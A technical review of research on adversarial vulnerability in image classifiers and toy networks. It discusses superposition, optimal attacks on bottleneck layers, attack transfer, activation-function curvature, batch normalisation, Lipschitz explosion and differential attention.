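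## Does packing many features into few dimensions create the weakness?

Many layers seem to hold more features than they have dimensions. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, for example, computes scores for 1,000 classes from a last hidden layer with 512 dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks do this by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap, which they call superposition. The overlap causes interference, because activating one feature also changes the readout of every feature whose direction overlaps with it.

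### Five features in two dimensions

Their toy model compresses a list of feature values x into fewer dimensions, h = Wx, and tries to recover them as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Column wᵢ of W is the direction of feature i. If the directions have length 1, the readout of feature j before the bias is

wⱼ·h = xⱼ + Σ xᵢ (wⱼ·wᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other features and is the interference.

When the model has five features to store in two dimensions, what it learns depends on how often the features are zero. If they are always active, it stores the two most important at right angles and drops the other three. When each feature is zero 80% of the time, it stores four as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stores all five as a regular pentagon, with neighbours 72° apart.

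In the pentagon, a single feature with value 1 gives its two neighbours a readout of cos 72° = 0.31 and the other two a readout of −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative readouts, and a bias of −0.31 removes the positive ones. The bias is too small when both neighbours of an inactive feature are active at once, because their contributions add up to 0.62 and half of that remains. If each feature is active on a tenth of inputs, independently of the others, this happens on only 1% of inputs and adds little to the training loss, but an attacker can activate both neighbours on purpose.

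Elhage and colleagues attacked these models with ℓ2 perturbations of up to a tenth of the average input length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension, roughly as expected from the geometry. If k unit directions are spread evenly over m dimensions, the squared overlaps of one feature with all k features, itself included, add up to k/m, which is 2.5 for the pentagon. An attack of length λ that changes each feature in proportion to its overlap shifts the readout by λ√(k/m). As long as the ReLU lets the signal through, the squared error grows in proportion to k/m.

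### The best attack on a bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues applied the idea to classification. In the simplest version of their synthetic task, the input x gives the evidence for each of k classes as one number, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. They can therefore recompute the correct label after an attack and count an error only if the attack left that label unchanged. The linear network maps x to h = Wₑx, which has m < k dimensions, and gives each class c the score z_c = w_c·h. Trained with cross-entropy, it reaches more than 95% accuracy.

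Suppose an attacker wants class t to overtake class s.

1. An input change δ moves h by Wₑδ.
2. The lead of t over s then changes by (w_t − w_s)·Wₑδ, which equals g·δ with g = Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s).
3. Among all changes of a given ℓ2 length, the one parallel to g makes this product largest (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality).

The best attack is therefore proportional to g = Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s), and the shortest one that closes the gap has length (z_s − z_t)/‖g‖. In the trained networks, the encoder wrote the evidence for each class along roughly the direction that the decoder read, so entry i of g is roughly wᵢ·(w_t − w_s), which is class i's overlap with the target minus its overlap with the source. If no two class directions overlap, this is zero for every class except s and t.

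Suppose five class directions are 72° apart in two dimensions, and an input has evidence 1 for class 1, 0.8 for class 2 and 0 for the others. Class 1 scores 1.247 and class 2 scores 1.109, so class 1 leads by 0.138. For an attack towards class 2, let g be the gradient of class 2's score minus class 1's score with respect to the evidence. Here g is (−0.691, 0.691, 1.118, 0, −1.118), which has length 1.859. The shortest change to the evidence that removes class 1's lead therefore has length 0.138/1.859 ≈ 0.074.

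| Class | Direction | Evidence | Change | Evidence after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | −0.028 | 0.972 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.8 | +0.028 | 0.828 |
| 3 | 144° | 0 | +0.045 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 216° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 288° | 0 | −0.045 | −0.045 |

After this change the two scores are equal, and a slightly larger change in the same direction makes the network answer class 2. Class 1 still has the most evidence, so the correct label has not changed. The largest changes are to the evidence for classes 3 and 5, which is irrelevant to whether the correct label is 1 or 2. These changes still affect the network's answer because class 3's direction lies closer to class 2's than to class 1's, and the opposite is true for class 5.

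With five orthogonal directions in five dimensions, the attacker would need a change of length 0.141, which would bring both classes to 0.9. Going further would change the correct label too. An attacker on the pentagon who could alter only classes 1 and 2 would also need 0.141, so the attacker's whole advantage on the pentagon comes from changing the unrelated classes. If evidence could not fall below zero, the attacker on the pentagon could not change class 5 and would need 0.093.

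The same calculation gives a general formula. For k directions spread evenly over m dimensions, and an input with evidence for only two classes whose directions are an angle θ apart, the shortest successful change is

√((1 − cos θ) · m/k)

times as long as with orthogonal directions. For the pentagon this is 0.53. If the two directions are nearly orthogonal, it is about √(m/k), so halving the required length takes four features per dimension.

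Stevinson and colleagues compared this prediction with the perturbations that PGD found. The cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30, versus about 0 for random directions. A decoder with a ReLU gave nearly the same figures. This is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks, because PGD follows the gradient, and in a linear network the gradient of the lead is g regardless of how the directions are arranged. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the formula alone does not establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability. Establishing that requires changing the overlap.

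### Removing the overlap

When the bottleneck is as wide as the number of classes, the synthetic network learns orthogonal directions, and Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts. They also forced one class direction to stay orthogonal to all the others, and attacks between the remaining classes did not change the evidence for that class. In a further experiment, they varied the number of classes at two widths and measured robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.2.

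| Width of the bottleneck | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The figures for one class per dimension are below 100%, presumably because robust accuracy also counts as failures the inputs that the network already got wrong and the changes that altered the correct label.

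Moving along a row increases both the overlap and the number of classes. With more classes, the two best ones tend to be closer together, which could lower robustness on its own. But 8 classes in two dimensions give 11.1%, while 10 classes in five dimensions give 87.2%, so the number of classes cannot be the main cause. Shi and colleagues point out that these controls are still limited because they change the width relative to the number of classes. The controls do not compare overlapping and orthogonal directions at the same width with more features than dimensions. That comparison is impossible because the orthogonal directions would not fit.

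### From the data to the geometry to transfer

The attack in the pentagon depends on which classes are neighbours. Suppose a second network learned the same pentagon with classes 3 and 5 swapped. Adding evidence for class 3 now pushes the representation towards class 1, and the perturbation from the table increases class 1's lead from 0.138 to 0.200. If the second network instead learned a rotated copy of the original pentagon, the attack works exactly as before, because g depends only on dot products, which rotation preserves.

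Transfer should therefore depend on whether networks learn the same arrangement, and Stevinson and colleagues tested whether the data determine this. They trained networks from different random starting weights on three kinds of data and compared 45 pairs of networks for each. The first kind had independent inputs. In the second, the evidence for certain pairs of classes tended to appear together. In the third, the classes formed a cycle, and nearby classes tended to appear together. The table gives the similarity of the arrangements for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, along with the transfer rates. Similarity is the correlation between the two networks' sets of pairwise cosines.

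| Data | Similarity of the arrangements | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 | 5% |
| Paired | 0.47 | 33% |
| Cyclic | 0.92 | 98% |

The classes can appear in any order around the circle when the data are independent, but in almost only one order when the data are cyclic. This account of transfer is more specific than the linear explanation because it predicts when attacks will fail to transfer as well as when they will succeed. It is not the only account, since the universal perturbation of Vardi and colleagues also comes from the shared training data but works without any bottleneck.

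How correlations between features shape their geometry is less settled. Stevinson and colleagues argue that features move apart to avoid interfering if they often appear together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found that such features can also cluster, because interference between them is useful. They trained an autoencoder to compress a record of which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage. Since "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, overlapping directions let each word help to reconstruct the other.

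Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours projecting the data onto its m most important directions, because the squared weights then add up to only m. Storing every feature separately and filtering the interference with a ReLU needs directions of about unit length, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of features, here 10,000. Prieto and colleagues found clear clusters of related words at 200 dimensions and weaker ones at 800, and the clusters returned when they added weight decay. They did not attack these models, but the result suggests why training would keep interference that an attacker could use.

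In image classifiers, the arrangement seems to depend on which classes are hard to tell apart. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 from scratch and found that "cat" lay near "dog" and that networks with different starting weights had similar overlaps. When they started from a network pretrained on millions of ImageNet pictures, it separated the ten classes almost perfectly, and the order of the classes varied randomly between runs. The transfer rates above come only from the synthetic task.

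### What happens in vision transformers

To test the account on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues put a linear bottleneck before the last layer of a 12-layer vision transformer. For each successful attack, they used the gradients with respect to the pixels to estimate how much the perturbation raises each class's score. They also calculated how much each class direction overlaps with w_t − w_s, which depends only on the last layer's weights. They then correlated the two measurements over all classes except the source and target. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, along with accuracy on images altered by blur, noise, weather effects and other common corruptions.

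| Bottleneck dimensions | Mean overlap | Correlation of profiles | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% |

The correlation falls from 0.89 to 0.16 as the bottleneck widens, as the account predicts. The same trend appeared on three other image sets, and with a ResNet-50 and an MLP-Mixer, a network without convolutions or attention.

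Much of this trend would appear whatever caused the attack to succeed. The scores are linear in the bottleneck, so each profile is the projection of a bottleneck vector onto the same class directions, and in two dimensions there are few ways for those vectors to differ. If the ten directions were evenly spaced and the attack moved the representation in a random direction that favoured the target over the source, the average correlation over all ten classes would be 2/π, or 0.64. With ten orthogonal directions, the second profile is zero for every class except the source and target, so there is nothing to correlate. The measure therefore describes which scores change once the representation has moved, but doesn't explain why a change of 2/255 per pixel moves it so far.

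Stevinson and colleagues use the accuracy columns to show that vulnerability is not just a loss of capacity, since accuracy on corrupted images follows clean accuracy and accuracy under attack does not. But the same columns are evidence against overlap in the last layer as the main cause. The overlap falls to a fifth of its value, yet accuracy under attack rises by only 2.3 points, and it drops from 20% to about 15% as a share of the images that the network classifies correctly without an attack. The layers before the bottleneck may still hold features in superposition, which widening the bottleneck would not change. The synthetic network has no such layers, which would explain why removing the bottleneck worked there.

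### Does weight decay make networks more fragile?

A layer can have many dimensions but use few of them. Stevinson and colleagues trained the vision transformer on CIFAR-10 without a bottleneck and raised the weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0. The number of directions needed to explain 95% of the representation's variance fell from 29 to 6, in a layer with 384 dimensions, and the correlation between the two profiles rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that ordinary regularisation may inadvertently make models vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

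The experiment supports only part of that. It shows that weight decay squeezes the representation into fewer dimensions and that attacks then have the structure seen with a bottleneck. But the results don't include robust accuracy at the different levels of weight decay, and we would expect a higher correlation from fewer dimensions alone. Weight decay could even improve robustness in another way, since an L2 penalty shrinks the leftover weights that Melamed and colleagues identified. Its net effect on robustness is still unknown.

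Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) give separate evidence that low-rank networks are fragile, and they explain it differently. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, they argue that compressible weights concentrate a layer's strength in a few directions. For example, a 100 × 100 matrix whose squared singular values add up to 100 can have a hundred singular values of 1, or four of 5 and the rest 0. In the second case, the matrix makes an input change along any of those four directions five times as long. In their experiments, networks with compressible weights were less robust across several architectures and data sets, and adversarial training did not remove the disadvantage.

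Stevinson and colleagues reply that rank does not determine the attack. Suppose three classes share two dimensions, with w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1). If w₃ points halfway between them, at (1, 1)/√2, an attack from class 1 to class 2 does not change class 3. If w₃ = (1, −1)/√2, the largest change falls on class 3. The rank is the same in both cases, but with evidence 1 for class 1 and 0.8 for class 2, the attacker needs a change of 0.141 in the first and 0.1 in the second. The two explanations are compatible because one concerns how much a layer amplifies a change and the other which scores the change affects.

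### Controlling superposition and robustness in toy models

Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition causes adversarial vulnerability and whether the reverse is also true, using the reconstruction model of Elhage and colleagues with 100 features and 20 dimensions. To control superposition, they trained 30 models on data with different levels of sparsity, from every feature always being active to each being active a tenth of the time. They attacked each model with a single gradient step, after adding a little noise so that inactive ReLUs would not mask the gradient. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension. When they computed the attacks from the weights instead, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99.

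Changing the sparsity changes the data as well as the superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in data should work against their finding, because sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs active for an attack to pass through.

The vulnerability curve has one dip, where the features form opposite pairs. Each feature then overlaps with only one other, and the overlap is negative, so the ReLU removes it. An attacker cannot switch on an inactive feature by activating its partner, which probably explains the dip. Vulnerability therefore depends on how the features are arranged as well as on how many there are per dimension.

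One experiment controlled robustness by training models on an equal mix of clean and adversarial examples. At a given sparsity, these models stored fewer features per dimension than models with standard training, and their features overlapped about half as much on average. They were also often more robust than their level of superposition would predict. Elhage and colleagues had found that a simpler form of adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating superposition took attacks with a norm 80% of the input's.

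*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) suggests that adversarial training reduces superposition because the model drops features that an attacker can easily overwrite. To imitate robust and non-robust features, Elimadi multiplied 30 of 100 features by 6.0 and the other 70 by 0.2. After adversarial training, the model had dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, whereas a model with standard training dropped none at the two highest levels.

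The clean result depends heavily on the numbers chosen. The attack budget was a tenth of the average input length, which the strong features mostly determine. At the highest sparsity the budget was about 0.9, while a weak feature was never larger than 0.2. An attacker could therefore change any weak feature by several times its size, so a model could gain little from keeping one. Features in photographs may not divide so clearly into strong and weak.

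### Counting features in real networks

No one has a list of the features in a trained image classifier, so researchers estimate them with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each activation of a layer as a sum of a few of them. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on existing ResNet-18 networks that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks better. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, because a layer with more features should be harder to reconstruct from a few of them.

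The better reconstruction could have another explanation, though the researchers could not think of one. The activations of a robust network might vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not the feature directions overlap less.

They also counted the dictionary entries that each image activated. At the last stage, PGD images activated 351 entries on average, 2.8 times as many as clean images. Images from the fast gradient sign method activated about as many as clean ones. An attack that exploits interference should activate many features at once, as the PGD images did. However, an autoencoder may also need more entries to represent any activation unlike those it was trained on.

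Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, got a different answer with another measure. They computed each dictionary entry's share pᵢ of the total activation and defined the effective number of features as

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four entries with equal shares give F = 4, while shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. On toy models, where the true superposition is known, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with it.

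Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training can raise or lower F, although it should always lower F if superposition causes vulnerability. F rose to as much as twice its original value on two-class tasks and fell by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Narrow networks lost features where wide ones gained them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in the early layers and grew up to fourfold in the deep ones. At a quarter of the usual width, the growth in the deep layers disappeared.

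If F counts features accurately, this rules out the simple claim that robust networks always hold fewer features. But Bereska and colleagues say F is a proxy that depends on the quality of the autoencoder and can rise when the autoencoder splits one feature into several. F also ignores how the feature directions are arranged, which the toy models suggest matters. A network could hold more features and still have less interference where it affects robustness. Robust networks might therefore have both better reconstruction and a higher F, but neither measure shows how much a real network's features overlap.

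### Sufficient, but not necessary

In the synthetic networks, overlapping feature directions create adversarial examples, and making the directions orthogonal removes them. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, and Shi and colleagues agree that it is unresolved whether superposition is necessary and how prevalent it is in deep networks generally. Gorton and Lewis consider superposition a possible primary cause, which would also explain the results of the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues.

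A model can be vulnerable to adversarial examples without packing many features into few dimensions. A linear classifier for two classes computes one score along one direction, so no features share its dimensions, yet standard training makes it fragile on the data set of Tsipras and colleagues. Feature averaging also produces fragile networks when there are fewer clusters than dimensions.

The geometry of an image classifier's last layer gives a rough estimate of how much superposition could contribute to the weakness. With 1,000 classes spread evenly over the 512 dimensions of a ResNet-18, the formula for the bottleneck model gives a shortest successful perturbation about 72% as long as it would be if the class directions were orthogonal. In the CIFAR-10 results of Ilyas and colleagues, adversarial training more than doubled the typical length of a successful perturbation, which is too large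 a difference for class overlap in the last layer to explain. Earlier layers may hold many more features per dimension, and Gorton and Lewis argue that the errors build up from layer to layer, but they have no way to change superposition in a real network and measure the effect. Bereska and colleagues propose limiting superposition through the architecture, for example with activation functions that discourage neurons from sharing features, and then testing whether robustness improves.

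## Which parts of the architecture matter, and how?

Researchers have changed activation functions, normalisation layers and layer sizes for reasons unrelated to superposition, and their results give some idea of which parts of a network affect its robustness.

At the usual perturbation budget, a network with standard training has near 0% robust accuracy whatever its components, so differences appear only at smaller budgets or in how steeply the output changes with the input. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks of moderate size classify about half the test images correctly under attack, and replacing one component typically changes that figure by a few percentage points.

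### How sharply should an activation function bend?

The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 when its input crosses zero. In adversarial training, both the attack and the weight update follow gradients, and *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that the jump makes those gradients poor. On ImageNet, improving the gradients for either the attack or the weight update gave more robust networks than the ReLU baseline. On CIFAR-10, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that the smooth function SiLU, which multiplies its input x by 1/(1 + e^(−x)), did best, but other smooth functions did not reliably beat ReLU.

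In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) measure how sharply the activation function bends by the largest absolute value of its second derivative, max|σ″|. They vary this curvature with a family of functions built from s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−αx)). The first member is softplus, a smoothed ReLU whose derivative is s. Each later member is x times the derivative of the one before it.

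| β | Activation σ(x) | Second derivative σ″(x) | Maximum, at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ln(1 + e^(αx))/α | s′ | α/4 |
| 1 | x·s | 2s′ + x·s″ | α/2 |
| 2 | x·s + x²·s′ | 4s′ + 5x·s″ + x²·s‴ | α |

At x = 0, s′ = α·s(1 − s) equals α/4 and the terms containing x vanish, which gives the maxima. A curvature of 7 therefore requires α = 28, 14 or 7. Softplus with α = 28 is almost a ReLU with a rounded corner, since its slope rises from 0.06 to 0.94 between x = −0.1 and x = 0.1.

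The researchers adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for each β and for values of α from 1 to 50, then ran AutoAttack at 8/255. The three robustness curves differed when plotted against α, but when plotted against curvature they nearly coincided below 15, and all three peaked between 4 and 10. The peak was in the same range for a larger network, for CIFAR-100 and for two other methods of adversarial training. At a curvature of 7, the three functions reached 54.5–54.8% robust accuracy, compared with 51.4% for ReLU and 51.7% for GELU, a smooth function common in transformers.

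Each setting had a single training run because adversarial training takes a lot of compute. Three functions each gained about three points, which is hard to attribute to luck, but the ends of the range are uncertain. The comparison also favours the new functions, which had a parameter to tune, while ReLU and GELU had none.

Curvature does not explain the ranking of the ready-made activations in the same comparison. ELU has a higher curvature than GELU (1.0 versus 0.8) but had the lowest robust accuracy of all (43.1%). ELU returns negative values, down to −1, for negative inputs. *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that robustness rose as the output on negative inputs became more positive, up to a plateau. So the shape of the function away from zero seems to matter as well.

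### Is a flatter loss the reason?

Yu and colleagues attribute the peak to the sharpness of the loss, meaning how steeply the loss rises when the weights move away from the trained solution. Earlier work associates sharp solutions with poor performance on new data. For a network f with one hidden layer and squared loss, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the weight from input j to neuron i is

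(vᵢ·σ′(zᵢ)·xⱼ)² + (f − y)·vᵢ·σ″(zᵢ)·xⱼ²

where zᵢ is the neuron's input and vᵢ its output weight. The second term grows with σ″ and with the error f − y, which tends to stay large in adversarial training. In deeper networks, the σ″ of every later layer contributes too. The researchers computed a root mean square of these second derivatives over all the weights and found that it was lowest when the curvature was between 4 and 10.

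However, they measured sharpness on networks with standard training and robustness on adversarially trained ones. The formula also explains only part of the result, because lower curvature should shrink the second term but the measured sharpness rose again below 4.

An earlier experiment is more consistent with the preferred range than with the explanation. Singla, Singla and colleagues (*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, 2021) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with x·s, the β = 1 member of the family. The table shows robust accuracy under PGD at the end of training.

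| α | Curvature | Training images | Test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 47.0% | 45.2% | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 56.2% | 48.9% | 7.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 69.7% | 49.6% | 20.1 |
| 4 | 2 | 83.0% | 49.9% | 33.1 |
| 10 | 5 | 89.2% | 50.6% | 38.6 |

Robust accuracy on test images rises up to a curvature of 5. The gain seems to come from fitting the training images better, since the gap between training and test images grows twentyfold. If a flatter loss were responsible, we would expect that gap to shrink.

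Singla and colleagues had a geometric reason to expect the opposite trend. Near an image, we can approximate the network's output by a quadratic function. Let c be the distance of the output from the decision threshold, g the length of its gradient, and ν its largest upward curvature with respect to the pixels. No perturbation shorter than

(g/ν)·(√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1)

can then change the class. With c = g = 1, this length is close to 1 for a nearly flat function, 0.73 for ν = 1 and 0.5 for ν = 4. In a two-layer network, ν tends to grow with σ″, so a sharper bend should make the network easier to fool if everything else stays the same. The table suggests that everything else does not stay the same.

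Activation functions with low curvature reduced robust overfitting, the tendency of robust test accuracy to peak and then fall as adversarial training continues. On CIFAR-100, the final robust accuracy was 24.3% with SiLU and 18.8% with ReLU. When training was stopped at the best point for each, both reached about 26%.

*RCR-AF* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group as the curvature study, gives a different explanation for almost the same function. It uses softplus with the input clipped to a limited range and gets its best result at α = 36, a curvature of 9. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.0%, against 49.8% for ReLU. The paper attributes the gain to lower Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. However, its bound keeps falling as α grows, so it does not predict that robustness peaks at an intermediate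 α.

Neither explanation accounts for the fact that curvature does not limit what the network can compute. Softplus with parameter α is softplus with parameter 1 applied to αx and then divided by α. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α therefore gives the same function at a different curvature. Any effect of curvature must come from training, for example from the scale of the starting weights or from weight decay. Similarly, gradient descent found the robust solution with the polynomial ReLU only when the starting weights were small. If the starting weights matter here too, the best range of curvature would probably shift with their scale.

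### A study that favours ReLU

Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*. They adversarially trained a modified ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each of eleven activation functions and recommended ReLU, which had 68.0% robust accuracy, compared with 49.7% for Softplus and 38.3% for GELU.

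Their test was weak because it used only the one-step fast gradient sign method. They also added random noise to the attacked images before classifying them, with a standard deviation of 0.1, about three times the perturbation budget. Noise of that size can disrupt a perturbation that the attacker computed without allowing for it. The 68.0% is therefore not comparable with the 51.4% that Yu and colleagues measured for ReLU under AutoAttack.

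The ranking also changed with the learning rate schedule. ReLU ranked first when the rate stayed fixed for all 200 epochs. When the rate fell during training, ReLU dropped to 50.7%, softplus rose to 58.9%, and three other functions also beat ReLU. Dang and colleagues still prefer ReLU because no alternative was better on both clean and robust accuracy. The reversal is hard to explain with any fixed ranking of activation functions, including one based on curvature.

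### What does batch normalisation do to robustness?

During training, batch normalisation subtracts the mean of each feature inside a network over the current batch of images, divides by the standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. At test time it uses averages stored during training. It makes deep networks faster and easier to train, so most convolutional networks include it.

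Batch normalization makes networks more fragile under standard training. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues, 2019) found that it reduced robustness to small perturbations and noise by double-digit percentages on five data sets. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) attributes this to the averages that batch normalization stores, which describe ordinary images and no longer match the features once an attacker has shifted them.

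Stored averages can't fully explain why batch normalisation increases adversarial vulnerability, because normalisation methods without them increase it too. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (2020) reports this for layer, group and instance normalisation, which compute their statistics within a single image. The paper's explanation is that normalisation leads networks to use more non-robust features. The evidence for this is indirect, because the paper shows that networks with normalisation are less linear around each image and takes local linearity as a sign of robust features.

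In *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), networks without batch normalisation were more robust but noticeably less accurate on test images and harder to train. The thesis suggests limiting the learned scales instead of removing the layers. At test time, a batch normalisation layer multiplies each feature by a fixed factor, and the largest factor is the layer's Lipschitz constant, so limiting the scales also limits this constant.

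In *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022) fine-tuned only the batch normalisation layers of a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples. This gave the network some robustness, although the other layers kept their fragile features. Training only the batch normalisation layers from scratch, with random weights everywhere else, gave no meaningful robustness. The scales and shifts can therefore also make a network more robust by turning down fragile features it already has.

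### A Lipschitz constant that grows exponentially with depth

Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) proved in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* that normalisation can make a network's worst-case sensitivity grow exponentially with depth, even when every weight matrix is orthogonal and so preserves lengths. In their model, each layer multiplies a batch of k examples with k features by an orthogonal matrix, then rescales each feature to length 1 across the batch. For every depth m, some choice of orthogonal matrices gives a Lipschitz constant of at least C·e^(γm), where C and γ are positive and do not depend on m. The main proof omits activation functions and mean subtraction, but appendices extend it to ReLU networks and to full batch normalisation.

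A batch of two examples, (1, 1) and (0.01, −0.01), shows where the sensitivity comes from. An orthogonal matrix can replace the two features by their sum and difference, each divided by √2, which turns the examples into (1.414, 0) and (0, 0.014). The second feature is now almost constant across the batch, but normalisation scales each feature to length 1, giving (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the second example had been (−0.01, 0.01), its output would have been (0, −1). An input change of length 0.028 therefore causes an output change of length 2, about 70 times as large.

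The proof relies on the difference between full-rank matrices and matrices that have lost rank, where one feature is a combination of the others.

1. Define the isotropy of a normalised batch X as det(XᵀX)^(1/k). It is 1 when the features are orthogonal and 0 when X has lost rank.
2. As long as the isotropy is below a chosen cap, some orthogonal matrix multiplies it by at least a fixed factor r > 1 in the next layer. Picking such a matrix at every layer lifts an exponentially small isotropy close to 1 in m layers.
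3. Start from a batch X₀ whose features are almost identical, and let Y₀ be the nearest matrix that has lost rank. The distance between them can be exponentially small in m.
4. Orthogonal matrices and rescaling cannot restore lost rank, so the batch that starts at Y₀ never recovers it.
5. The batch that starts at X₀ ends with nearly orthogonal features, and such a matrix is at least a fixed distance from every matrix that has lost rank. Dividing this fixed distance by the exponentially small one gives the bound.

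A linear readout with its threshold halfway between the two outputs misclassifies the perturbed input. The clean input has a constant margin, but a perturbation that shrinks exponentially with depth is enough to change its class.

This is a worst case. In the researchers' simulations, the pair of inputs from the proof separated exponentially with depth, but for random pairs of nearby inputs the ratio of output to input distance barely changed. Depth may not be essential either, because in the two-feature case, moving the second example closer to zero makes the ratio arbitrarily large after a single layer. Practical implementations prevent this by adding a small constant before dividing.

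The proof also depends on computing the scale from the input itself. A deployed network with batch normalisation uses stored averages, so its normalisation layers are fixed multiplications and the proof does not apply. A similar effect could still occur, because a feature that hardly varied in training has a small stored standard deviation, and dividing by it magnifies any perturbation that moves the feature. The learned scale can offset this, but whether it does depends on the trained weights, which the theorem does not address.

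### Noise inside and outside the image's own subspace

Soleymani and colleagues tested the idea on trained networks by treating each image as a matrix of pixels. Most photographs are close to a low-rank matrix, because a few row and column patterns account for most of the picture. The singular value decomposition gives these patterns and their strengths, called singular values. Changing only the strengths keeps the image within the subspace spanned by its original patterns, while adding independent noise to every pixel introduces new patterns and raises the rank.

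One study compared four kinds of noise at equal energy: pixel noise, one random value per row, one random value per column, and noise on the singular values. Noise on the singular values did much less damage than the other three, both on a ResNet-56 with batch normalisation trained on CIFAR-10 and on small networks for handwritten digits and clothing. Matched networks without batch normalisation tended to lose accuracy gradually as the noise grew, while those with it often stayed accurate at first and then dropped sharply.

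The rank of the image is a doubtful explanation for this. Row and column noise were among the harmful kinds, yet they often left the rank measures unchanged or lowered them. A loss of rank also means something different in the theorem, where the matrix is a batch of examples, than in the experiment, where it is a single image. Networks may tolerate noise on the singular values because it only strengthens or weakens patterns already in the image. All the noise was random, so the experiment tested resistance to corruption but not to attacks.

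### Why can subtracting two attention maps backfire?

Transformers process an image as a sequence of patches. An attention layer computes a map A of weights that set how much each patch draws on the others, and outputs the weighted sums AV, where V holds the patches' values. Differential attention computes two maps and outputs (A₁ − λA₂)V, where λ is learned, starting from 0.8. The subtraction should cancel attention to irrelevant patches.

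Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, showed that it can also amplify perturbations. Let G₁ and G₂ be the lengths of the two maps' gradients with respect to the input, and θ the angle between them. The squared length of the combined gradient is

G₁² + λ²G₂² − 2λ·G₁·G₂·cos θ

With λ = 0.8 and gradients of equal length, the combined gradient is 0.2 times as long as G₁ if the two gradients point the same way, 1.28 times if they are perpendicular and 1.8 times if they are opposed. Noise mostly cancels when it affects both maps alike, but an attacker can look for a perturbation that raises one map where it lowers the other, so that the subtraction adds the two effects. Takahashi and colleagues argue that training favours opposed gradients, because the subtraction sharpens attention only if the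 maps respond differently to the same patches. The gradients were opposed most of the time in their one-layer networks.

Researchers trained small vision transformers in the standard way and measured how often an attack with a budget of only 1/255 changed the models' predictions on CIFAR-10.

| Starting value of λ | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 41% | 68% | 85% | 75% | 50% | 42% |

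Single-layer networks with differential attention were more fragile than those with ordinary attention. Their vulnerability rose as the starting value of λ, the weight on the subtracted attention map, increased to 0.8, then fell at higher values. The rise fits the formula, but the fall does not, because opposed gradients should keep adding up as λ grows. The researchers suggest that too strong a subtraction reduces vulnerability, but they don't give a mechanism. Since λ changes during training, its starting value may also be a poor guide to its final one.

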